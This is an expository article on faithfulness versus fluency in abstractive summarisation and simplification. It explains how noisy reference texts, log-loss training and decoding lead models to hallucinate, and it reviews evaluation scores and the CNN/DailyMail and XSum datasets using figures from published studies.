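# Faithfulness and fluency in abstractive summarisation and simplification: how reference texts shape the trade-off

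## How a model learns to write fluently and to add unsupported facts

Text summarisation produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its most important information. Text simplification rewrites a text so that people who would struggle with the original, such as children, language learners or patients, can follow it. A simplification may be longer than its source, and a summary may be as hard to read as the original document. In both tasks, the new text should read well and make no claims that the source doesn't support. Language models have written fluently for years, but they are less reliable at avoiding unsupported claims, and much of the reason is the human-written examples they learn from.

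### From source to output

An extractive summariser copies the most important sentences of the source unchanged, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) rates the abstractive method as more prone to false statements, since each paraphrase can introduce an error. Simplification is nearly always abstractive, because copying a hard sentence doesn't make it easier to read.

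Much of the research on this problem used encoder-decoder models, which also dominate machine translation. The textbook chapter *Machine Translation* describes how they work. An encoder turns each token of the source (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A decoder then writes the output from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source vectors and the tokens already written. It selects one, adds it to the output, and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

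Training has two stages, and BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a typical case. In pre-training, the researchers damaged ordinary text and trained the model to restore it. They used 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages, masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled the sentences. Most of the model's fluency comes from this stage. Pre-training may also encourage the model to add plausible words that its input does not contain, because it must do this to restore masked text.

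Fine-tuning, the second stage, uses pairs of a source text and a reference, which is a human-written summary or simplification of that source. The encoder processes the source, and training adjusts the model so that the decoder gives the reference a higher probability. The decoder predicts each word of the reference from the source and the reference's preceding words, even if it would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing. The procedure does not distinguish words that the source supports from words that came from the writer's own knowledge.

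Most large language models now in general use have no separate encoder. They take the source as the beginning of a text and generate the summary as its continuation, but fine-tuning them on references uses the same objective.

### Fluent, faithful, factual, abstractive

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, and a reader can judge it without looking at the source. An output is faithful if the source states or implies every statement in it. An output is factual if its statements are true, whether or not the source contains them.

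An invented example separates them. Suppose a local paper prints this:

> Engineers closed the Alder Bridge after an inspection found cracks in two cables. The bridge will stay shut for about six weeks, and buses will use the northern tunnel.

Suppose too that the article is accurate, and that the bridge opened in 1931, which the article does not mention.

| Output | Fluent | Faithful | Factual |
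|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked cables will keep the Alder Bridge shut for about six weeks. | yes | yes | yes |
| Cracked cables will keep the Alder Bridge shut for about six months. | yes | no | no |
| Alder Bridge it is shut, six weeks about, cables two having cracks. | no | yes | yes |
| Cracked cables will keep the Alder Bridge, which opened in 1931, shut for about six weeks. | yes | no | yes |

Someone who has not read the article would probably trust any of the smooth sentences and distrust the clumsy one, even though it contains no factual error. A summary can also be faithful but false. If the paper had misprinted "sixteen weeks" as "six weeks", a faithful summary would repeat the error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example of the difference between faithfulness and factuality, in which a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars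 and asks where the games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

Researchers disagree about whether the sentence containing "1931" is a fault. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) accept additions that are true and improve the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus. They argue that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarise, and that a sports report is better for showing some understanding of the game. However, readers cannot check an addition against the source, so they would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1958.

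People easily mistake abstractiveness, how far an output uses its own wording, for unfaithfulness. The usual measure is the share of words or word sequences in the output that are not in the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, object that this share does not account for the length of the source. They propose scores built on the cube of the share of new words, and they use the ratio between a summary's cubed share and its reference's to pick out summaries that a person should check for hallucination. The bridge example shows the limits of this method. The faithful sentence "Damage means a month and a half without the Alder Bridge" has seven new words out of eleven, while the false "six months" sentence has three out of twelve. Against the same reference, the faithful sentence's ratio would be about sixteen times as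 high.

### Two ways of being unfaithful

The common name for unsupported content is hallucination. Maynez and colleagues use the term for any part of a summary that the source does not support, except paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source (as "six months" does), from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material the source lacks. An extrinsic hallucination may be true ("opened in 1931") or false ("opened in 1958").

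Their example is a BBC article about the Conservatives choosing Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because it wrongly combines a name and an office that are both in the article. Another model's summary mentioned "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. The human-written reference also contains an extrinsic addition, the election year of 2016, which is correct but not given in the article.

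Maynez and colleagues suspect that a model garbles source content when it represents the source poorly, and adds unsupported content when its decoder relies too little on the source and generates whatever text usually comes next, especially if its training ignored mismatches between sources and references.

Recent work on chatbots uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Because chatbots often answer without a source text, Bang and colleagues call an answer extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic when it is inconsistent with what the user supplied. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same definitions. Under these definitions, a detail in a summary can count as intrinsic merely because the input does not support it. The older definitions are more useful for summaries and simplifications, since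 there is always a source to check against and it matters whether a model misread that source or went beyond it.

### Why the training objective teaches additions

A noisy reference contains statements that its paired source does not support. The Goldsmith summary is noisy because it includes an unsupported year. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give another example, taken from Gigaword, a large collection of news text paired with headlines. The source is a sentence about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system for personal computers. The headline says that the upgrade becomes available to businesses "Thursday", but the source doesn't mention a day.

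What a model makes of such pairs depends on the quantity that training minimises. That quantity is almost always the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference. For a source x and a reference y of n words,

loss = −log p(y | x) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x) ]

The loss is near zero when the model gives every word of the reference a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability of any word falls towards zero. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all pairs. No term in the formula depends on whether y follows from x. Maynez and colleagues note that maximising the likelihood of references does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

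In a hypothetical set of 100 articles like the one about the bridge, each article has a one-sentence reference. None of the articles includes the day of the closure, but the journalists knew it. Sixty of the references end with a weekday, such as "on Monday", and each of the five weekdays appears 12 times. The other 40 leave out the day. Nothing in an article indicates whether its reference will include a day, or which one.

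Let p be the probability with which the model adds a day. The choice between adding one and stopping contributes, on average,

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

to the loss. The expression is smallest where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.6. So the best model by this standard adds a day exactly as often as the references do, and gives each of the five days a probability of 0.12. With natural logarithms the contribution is then about 0.67. A more faithful model that added a day only once in a hundred times would incur 2.77, roughly four times as much, and a model that never added one would have an infinite loss. (The choice among the five days adds the same amount in every case, so it does not affect the comparison.) Kang and Hashimoto develop this sensitivity to bad references into a formal argument and a remedy.

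The number of errors that reach the reader depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. One option is sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. About 60 of every 100 sampled outputs add a day. One in five of those days is right by luck, so 12 are correct and 48 are wrong.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, does worse. After "Engineers closed the Alder Bridge", the word "on" has a probability of 0.6 and the full stop 0.4, so greedy decoding adds "on". A day must then follow, and the five days are equally likely, so all 100 outputs name a day and about 80 name the wrong one. Yet the most likely whole sentence is the one with no day, which has a probability of 0.4, against 0.12 for each sentence that names one. The *Beam Search* page of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives a numerical example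 of the same effect, in which greedy choices lead to a sequence with a probability of 0.048, while taking the second most likely word at the second step leads to one with 0.054.

The result depends on the word "on", which pools the probability of all five days. In the clipped style of the Gigaword headline, where "Thursday" follows directly, greedy decoding would compare 0.4 for stopping with 0.12 for each day, and stop. Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares them later, would also find the sentence without a day, even if it kept only two. But a more thorough search helps here only because the unsupported content is spread over five alternatives. If the 60 references had all ended with the same unsupported phrase, such as "police said", that ending would have a probability of 0.6, and a search for the most likely sentence would pick it every time.

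None of these cases makes the output less fluent. "On Friday" is good English and appears where sentences often have such a phrase. Kang and Hashimoto point out that a reference that leads a model to hallucinate may still contain valid information about how to write a fluent sentence. The same 60 references therefore train the model both to write well and to invent dates.

### Three automatic scores

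Researchers compare models mainly by automatic scores, and the older scores also depend on the references. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a set of scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs an output shares with one or more human-written summaries, without using the source text. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

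A noisy reference therefore distorts the score as well as the training. Suppose the reference reads "Cracked cables shut the Alder Bridge on Tuesday", but the source doesn't give the day. In the faithful output "Cracked cables shut the Alder Bridge", all six words match, covering six of the reference's eight. This gives a ROUGE-1 score (the harmonic mean of the two shares) of 0.857. The output "Cracked cables shut the Alder Bridge on Friday" matches in seven words out of eight both ways and scores 0.875. Adding the wrong day raises the score because the word "on" matches. Katwe and colleagues point out more generally that a high ROUGE score is no sign of faithfulness when output and reference both go beyond the source.

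SARI is the corresponding score for simplification. It compares an output with both the source and the references to measure whether the output added, kept and deleted the same words as the reference writers did. It was designed to give a low score to an output that copies the source unchanged, but it also gives credit for any added word that appears in a reference, even if the source does not support it.

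An entailment score doesn't require a reference text. A classifier estimates whether the output (the hypothesis) follows from the source (the premise), as *TRUE* (2022) describes. Some versions work sentence by sentence. For example, *PrefixNLI* (2025) reports the share of summary sentences that the source entails, and measures fluency separately.

Entailment scores also have weaknesses. Maynez and colleagues warn that anyone can game them by copying a document's first sentence, since it always follows from the document. The scores can also miss unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of summaries of clinical trials, compared three such scores with human ratings of 51 source-summary pairs. The best score had a correlation of only 0.30 with the overall human rating of faithfulness, and agreement was weakest on unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the finding makes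 sense because an addition that fits the topic and contradicts nothing is hard for a classifier to catch.

### The task or the references

Clean references alone may not solve the problem in the weekday example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a model to the distribution of language produces errors even when the training text contains none. In simplified form, they show that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or as plausible but invalid. Their clearest example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They expect noisy training text to increase errors further.

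This result does not apply directly to summarisation. A model has to recall a birthday from memory, but the facts for a summary are in the source, and a model could learn from clean references to state only what the source supports. A model that learns this rule may still apply it badly. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that arise because a model is poor at a task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. Intrinsic hallucinations in summaries look more like this kind of error than like errors about birthdays. Maynez and colleagues blame both the models and the data. They compared four systems trained on the same references, and the one that started from a pre-trained model produced the most faithful summaries.

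The tasks themselves also encourage additions. A writer who compresses ten sentences into one has to generalise and draw inferences, and some inferences will be wrong. Simplifying "hypertension" for a patient may require explaining what it is, and the source often won't include that explanation. Cleaning the reference texts doesn't remove this pressure unless outputs are required to copy the source.

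The tension between fluent rewriting and faithfulness has at least two possible origins, the task itself and the reference texts. If the references cause most of it, changing them while keeping the model fixed should remove most unsupported statements and leave the prose as smooth and as freely worded as before. If the task causes most of it, better references should help only up to a point, and further gains in faithfulness should come with more copying or stiffer sentences.

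## CNN/DailyMail: news highlights and models that copy

CNN/DailyMail pairs about 312,000 news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the news site published with each one. For years it was the most widely used English dataset for summarisation, as Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) note in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*. Its references keep close to the wording of their articles, so it is a useful first test of whether noisy references cause most unsupported statements. If they do, models trained on this set should make few such statements.

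### From quiz questions to summaries

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected the highlights to make reading-comprehension questions, not to teach summarisation. They used 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. They made each question by deleting a name from a highlight and asking a model to find it in the article. For example, one highlight said that a BBC producer would not press charges against the presenter Jeremy Clarkson, and the model had to supply the producer's name. They discarded any question whose answer did not appear in the article.

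Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, turned the questions back into highlights and joined all the highlights of each story, in their original order, into one summary. This presumably brought back some names that the articles lack. Articles in their training set average 766 words, and summaries average 53 words in three or four bullets. Their models used a version with codes in place of names. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used the text with its original names, with 287,226 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing.

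Some highlights are not summaries at all. Guo and colleagues found a reference that reads, in full, "Bachelorette spoiler alert".

### How much of a highlight comes from the article

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures of copying. Both start by splitting a summary into fragments, the longest runs of words that also appear in the article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that a word belongs to, with new words counting as zero:

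coverage = (sum of fragment lengths) / (words in summary)

density = (sum of squared fragment lengths) / (words in summary)

One possible summary of the earlier article about the Alder Bridge is "Engineers closed the Alder Bridge for about six weeks after finding cracks." Of its twelve words, only "finding" is new. The fragments are "Engineers closed the Alder Bridge" (five words), "for about six weeks" (four), "after" (one) and "cracks" (one). Coverage is 11/12, or 0.92, and density is (25 + 16 + 1 + 1)/12, or 3.6. Copying the article's first sentence would give a coverage of 1 and a density of 13.

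Neither coverage nor density measures faithfulness. The false sentence "The northern tunnel will stay shut" consists of two three-word fragments copied from the article, so it has a coverage of 1 and a density of 3.

CNN/DailyMail had higher coverage and density than any other dataset or publisher that Grusky and colleagues examined. They plotted the values without giving averages, but one of their other results allows an estimate of coverage. When they joined the fragments of each reference and scored the resulting text against that reference, ROUGE-1 was 93.36. Every word in such a text matches, so the score implies a coverage of about 0.88. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) counted new words directly and found that they made up 12.4% of the references, which also implies a coverage of about 0.88.

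However, the highlights are less extractive than this suggests. Durmus and colleagues also found that 51% of the word pairs and 71% of the three-word sequences in the references were new, and only 1.4% of reference sentences were exact copies. The writers mostly used the article's words but reordered them. This explains why researchers describe the dataset so differently. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) rejects it as a poor choice for studying faithfulness because its references are so extractive. But in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021), Tejaswin, Naik and Liu labelled 200 of the references by hand and classed only 18% as extractive and 64% as paraphrase or inference.

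### The copy mechanism

Early neural summarisers could only write words from a fixed vocabulary, and they handled rare words badly. See and colleagues give an example in which Nigeria's president-elect promised to "thwart criminals". The summariser replaced the uncommon "thwart" with "destabilize" and then described a nonexistent plan to destabilise Nigeria's economy.

Their remedy, the pointer-generator, can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. It chooses each word of the summary as follows:

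1. The model compares the decoder's current state with the vector of every article word and converts the results into weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention, and aᵢ is the weight on the word at position i.
2. It averages the article's vectors using those weights. From this average and the decoder's state it computes P_vocab, a probability for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary.
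3. From the same average, the decoder's state and the previous word of the summary, it computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to rely on the vocabulary.
4. It mixes the two options. The probability of a word w is

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (sum of aᵢ over every position i where w occurs in the article)

Suppose p_gen is 0.2 and the model puts 0.7 of its attention on "Alder", a name outside its vocabulary. The first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.7, so "Alder" has a probability of 0.56. An older model would have had to print an unknown-word marker instead. If "bridge" has a vocabulary probability of 0.3 and its two occurrences in the article together receive 0.15 of the attention, its probability is 0.06 + 0.12, or 0.18.

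Training uses the ordinary log loss on P(w), so the model learns when to copy without explicit labels. Copying often helps here, since about seven of every eight words in a reference also occur in the article. The copying mechanism raised ROUGE-1 from 31.3 to 36.4. Adding a penalty for returning to the same part of the article stopped the model from repeating itself and raised the score to 39.5.

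The finished model copied far more than the reference writers had, reproducing whole article sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% in the references. p_gen averaged 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 when the model wrote summaries by itself. See and colleagues think it fell because the model no longer had the reference's preceding words to guide it. Decoding probably added to the copying, since it searches for the most likely summary. A sentence can be rephrased in many ways, each with a small probability, while the article's own wording is a single option, so the search tends to find the copy.

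How much a model copies depends more on the references than on the mechanism. Durmus and colleagues found that the same architecture copied no sentences from the source when trained on XSum, a set of BBC stories whose one-sentence summaries use much more new wording.

### Errors at the joins

A copied sentence is nearly always faithful and grammatical. When the pointer-generator didn't copy a whole sentence, it often shortened one or joined pieces of several, and errors arose there. See and colleagues present one of its summaries as accurate apart from repetition, but its first sentence says the president-elect plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of Nigeria". In the article, he promises to fight corruption in the whole country and to curb violence in the northeast. Durmus and colleagues give a starker example from another system. The article reported the death of the world's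 oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, but the summary said she died on that date.

These are intrinsic hallucinations, built from the article's own words. Durmus and colleagues found that models trained on CNN/DailyMail contradicted the article more often than they added to it, while additions were more common in models trained on XSum.

They also measured how often such errors occurred in four systems from 2017 to 2019. They excluded every output sentence copied exactly from an article sentence or from a continuous part of one. They then drew 200 meaningful sentences per system from the rest and asked crowdworkers whether each was faithful. The last column below gives an estimate for all of a system's sentences, assuming the copied ones were faithful.

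| System | Copied sentences | Other sentences judged faithful | Estimated unfaithful share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 70% | 70% | 9% |
| FastRL | 49% | 68% | 16% |
| BottomUp | 26% | 64% | 27% |
| BertSum | 14% | 95% | 4% |

Among the first three systems, which had no pre-training, the error rate rose as copying fell. They were about equally unreliable when they rewrote, and the pointer-generator had a lower error rate mainly because it rewrote less. BertSum, which starts from a pre-trained encoder, had the same references and copied least, yet it made the fewest errors. Most of the older systems' mistakes therefore came from weak models, not noisy references. However, more than half of BertSum's sentences were article sentences with some words deleted, so its rewriting was modest.

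### The critique of 2019

By 2019, scores on this dataset had stopped improving much. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) that the data and the scoring were partly to blame. Pre-trained models soon replaced the systems they tested, but researchers kept using the dataset and ROUGE.

In the first check, simple search patterns found unwanted text from web scraping, such as links to other stories, placeholder text and stray HTML code, in 0.47% of the training references, 5.92% of the validation references and 4.19% of the test references. These figures exclude flaws that such patterns can't detect, such as an unsupported date in a fluent highlight.

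The second problem was that a model could do well on this dataset by learning to copy from the start of the article. News stories put the main points first, and when annotators marked the important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60% of their choices fell in the first third. Using an article's first three sentences as the summary scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, while the 13 systems compared scored between 39.5 and 41.6. The same systems scored between 52 and 79 when measured against those first three sentences instead of the reference summaries.

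The highlights are also only one of many reasonable selections. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarise 100 articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. On average, at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.6 of the roughly 17 sentences in an article. Scoring against a single reference therefore penalises many good summaries. For the output of the 13 systems, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.08 with judges' ratings of factual consistency.

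Finally, they read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them, or 30%. One summary said that Brady Olson, a teacher who had tackled a teenage gunman at his school, had opened fire. The 30% is a share of whole summaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the table's figures for sentences. If 9% of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, about 31% of four-sentence summaries will contain at least one error.

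### Is the dataset clean?

CNN/DailyMail is known as the clean dataset among the large news sets. Guo and colleagues applied three automatic consistency scores to its references and to those of two BBC collections, and CNN/DailyMail came first on all three by a wide margin. They attribute this to its low abstraction and do not treat it as a sign of quality. They also removed every pair that fell in the bottom quarter on any of the scores, which left 54% of the training data. A BART model fine-tuned on the remaining pairs did slightly better on two of the scores and slightly worse on the third, a weaker result than on the BBC sets.

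CNN/DailyMail looks worse in the hand labels. Tejaswin and colleagues found that 18% of the 200 references they labelled relied on a name, date, event or other fact missing from the article. They call the set "relatively cleaner" because the figure was about 45% for Gigaword and 55% for XSum. The labelling took some judgement, since the two annotators initially agreed on only 68% of the CNN/DailyMail references.

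Flores and Cohan (2024) reported a much higher figure in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. They fine-tuned BART on the dataset and found unsupported entities in 68.1% of its summaries. Their method uses software to extract names, dates and numbers from the article and the summary, and flags the summary if any of its entities is not among those extracted from the article.

The model is probably not the main reason for the gap. The same matching flagged 74 of the first 100 references in the test set, but going by Tejaswin and colleagues' labels, the number should be about 18. Their 18% also includes missing facts that involve no entity, which the matching can't detect. The samples are small and different, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Either human readers overlook many additions or the matching raises many false alarms.

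The software can easily raise false alarms. Depending on how strictly it compares entities, it may flag "6 weeks" where the article has "six weeks", or a name that it recognised in the summary but not in the article. Flores and Cohan restricted the check to a few entity types to avoid trouble with synonyms. They say that the flagged entities they looked at were often real hallucinations, but they don't report a false-alarm rate. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) points out that the more entities a summary contains, the less likely it is that all of them match, so false alarms are a bigger problem for longer summaries. If every summary had eight entities and the matching failed on 15% of entities at random, the software would flag 73% of the summaries.

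The way Flores and Cohan trained BART may also have raised the 68.1%. They started from a version already fine-tuned on XSum, whose references contain many additions, and trained it on CNN/DailyMail for a single pass. The choice of model also matters. With loss truncation, a training method that ignores the references a model predicts least well, the matching flagged 58.8% of BART's summaries but only 25.7% of those by another pre-trained model, Flan-T5.

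The matching also misses the errors most typical of this dataset. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that models' mistakes most often involve wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Matching catches a wrong name only if it appears nowhere in the article, and it does not check pronouns. It would accept Brady Olson's name in the summary that made him the gunman, and the date in the summary that gave a woman's date of birth as the date of her death. The 68.1% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error rate. For the references themselves, the hand-labelled error rate of about one in five is the better estimate, and it is lower than the rates for rival datasets.

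## XSum: the opening sentence of a news story as its summary

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail copied so much that they had little opportunity to invent anything. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, designed XSum, short for extreme summarisation, to be a dataset on which copying would not work. It pairs BBC news stories with single-sentence summaries written by professional journalists. These sentences are fluent and presumably true, but many contain facts missing from the paired articles. Early systems trained on XSum put unsupported material into about three out of four summaries.

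### Removing the first sentence

BBC web stories often open with a sentence that sums up the story, and the page's code labels that sentence as the introduction. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived stories from 2010 to 2017 and removed the opening sentence from each to use as the reference summary of the remaining text. They used 204,045 of these pairs for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. The remaining text averages 431 words and the reference summary 23.

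Copying sentences from the article works poorly on these pairs. The first sentence left in an XSum article gets a ROUGE-1 score of 16.3, while the opening sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles get 29.2 and 40.7. Even the best-matching sentence in each XSum article averages 29.8. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words and 83% of the word pairs in XSum references do not appear in the article, against about 17% and 54% for CNN and the Daily Mail. The pointer-generator, the copying model described earlier, took more than 85% of its four-word sequences from the article when trained on CNN/DailyMail, but only 4% when trained on XSum.

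The opening sentence of a news story is part of the story, not a summary of the rest. After giving someone's full name and office there, a journalist can assume the reader knows them and has no reason to repeat them. One XSum reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The paired article begins by placing "the incident" on a beach south-west of Lisbon. A reader can infer Portugal from Lisbon, and later sentences explain the incident.

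Other articles lack details that appear in their reference summaries. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, describe one that starts with a fire crew still at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". The reference mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, but the article includes neither the factory's trade nor the county. To reproduce that reference, a model must draw on outside knowledge of what Plasgran makes and where Wimblington is, or guess.

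To find out how common this is, Dong and colleagues used software to identify entities such as people, places and organisations in the references and articles. They linked each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that "US" and "United States" counted as the same place. Depending on the type of entity, 60% to 79% of those in the references did not appear in the article. The figure for locations was 59.9%. About a third of these missing locations appeared in Wikidata facts directly connected to something in the article, such as the county that Wimblington belongs to. Longer chains of facts added almost nothing. About 40% of all the locations in the references were therefore in neither the article nor the facts directly connected to it. The article may still support some of these, since the software looks only for the entity itself and not for sentences that imply it.

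### How often references and models add material

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, the reference and the outputs of four systems:

- the pointer-generator
- TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues had designed for XSum and which also receives information about the article's topics
- TranS2S, an encoder-decoder trained only on XSum
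- BertS2S, which has the same design as TranS2S but starts from a pre-trained model

Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article. They marked every unsupported stretch of words and labelled it as an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The table gives percentages of each system's 500 summaries.

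| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| References | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not judged |

The unanimity rule lowers these figures. Maynez and colleagues sent 1,869 of the 2,000 system outputs (93%) to a later truth check because they contained a marked hallucination, but only 77% count as containing one under the unanimity rule.

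As in the weekday example, the systems added material nearly as often as the references did. The journalists knew the details they added, but the systems usually got theirs wrong. Three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each unfaithful output was true as a whole. Even for the best system, BertS2S, they agreed that only 7.8% of summaries were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were wrong, though their own figures give 65.3 out of 73.1, or 89%. The share is 97% for the pointer-generator. The researchers presumed the references were true and did not check them.

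Noisy references explain the intrinsic errors less well. A few references contain such errors by the annotators' standard. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" above a story that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. But the systems made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the references, and Maynez and colleagues attribute the excess to a poor grasp of the article. The pointer-generator, which can copy words directly, had the fewest summaries with additions and the most with intrinsic errors. Its hallucinations were also longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1 for BertS2S.

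The annotators also read each summary without its article and marked repetition and incoherence, which are failures of fluency. They found incoherence in 20.3% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 9.5% of BertS2S's, but BertS2S's hallucination rate was only about two points lower. Across all the summaries, repetition and incoherence had correlations of less than 0.07 with faithfulness, so readers could have learned almost nothing about a summary's faithfulness from how well it read.

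### Six summaries of the Goldsmith story

The article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy shows how ROUGE scores such errors. The reference reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the conservatives", followed by "it has been announced". The article reports that he won an online primary with 70% of the vote, and it mentions the Tory nomination. It does not give the year of the election, but it says the current mayor will step down "next year", so a reader who knew the publication date could work out the year.

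The table covers the four systems in the human study and two others, ConvS2S and GPT-Tuned. ConvS2S is TConvS2S without the topic information. GPT-Tuned is a fine-tuned GPT model that Maynez and colleagues left out of the human study because it scored so poorly.

| System | Summary, shortened | Fault | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | none | 66.7 |
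| ConvS2S | Zac Goldsmith "has been elected as the new mayor of London" | false result | 53.3 |
| TConvS2S | "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" will stand for mayor | "former" | 50.0 |
| Pointer-generator | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor" | wrong name, party and result | 45.7 |
| GPT-Tuned | "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" wants to be Labour's candidate in 2016 | wrong name and party | 42.4 |
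| TranS2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is a candidate for mayor | wrong candidate and office | 35.3 |

The faithful summary scores highest, but the order of the others has little to do with accuracy. The ConvS2S summary names the winner of an election that had not yet happened, yet it scores higher than the TConvS2S summary, whose only mistake is the word "former". Both match eight words of the reference, and ConvS2S scores higher because its sentence is two words shorter. Its eighth match counts only because the scoring software reduces "elected" and "election" to the same stem. The GPT-Tuned summary is the only one that includes the year, which is correct, but it is about a politician who does not exist.

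### Choosing summaries by entailment

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the human judgments of faithfulness, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE-1 reached 0.197. BERTScore, which compares word vectors from the output and the reference and so gives credit for synonyms, did no better, at 0.190. An entailment classifier reached 0.431, although it was trained on pairs of single sentences, not news articles. Its correlation with human judgments of truth was 0.264.

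The method that did worst, at 0.044, generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. In one summary, a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The method missed this error because it generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer in both texts was "coal".

An entailment score needs no reference summary, so a system can also use it to choose which summary to output. For each article, Maynez and colleagues chose, from the four systems' summaries, the one that the classifier rated most likely to follow from the article. Compared with always using BertS2S, this choice raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.42 to 35.93.

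Part of this drop in ROUGE comes from the set-up rather than from faithfulness itself. Three of the four candidates had lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S, so choosing any of them was likely to lower the average. The references also contain additions that a faithful summary cannot match. When Maynez and colleagues trained the classifier further on their annotators' judgments, it chose faithful summaries 31.7% of the time with a ROUGE-1 of 37.31, recovering more than half of the loss without reducing faithfulness. The selection probably also reduced fluency, which ROUGE doesn't measure directly, since the other three systems wrote more incoherent sentences than BertS2S.

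### Are true additions acceptable?

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, take the same view and try to separate true additions from false ones. In one of their examples, the article only uses the name "Mr Juncker", but a BART model trained on XSum generates "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name were correct, and they help a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

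Cao and colleagues labelled all 2,838 entities in 800 of BART's summaries by hand. The article supported 67.7% of them, 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were false additions and 1.9% were intrinsic errors. So about half of the added entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that only about one in ten unfaithful summaries was true.

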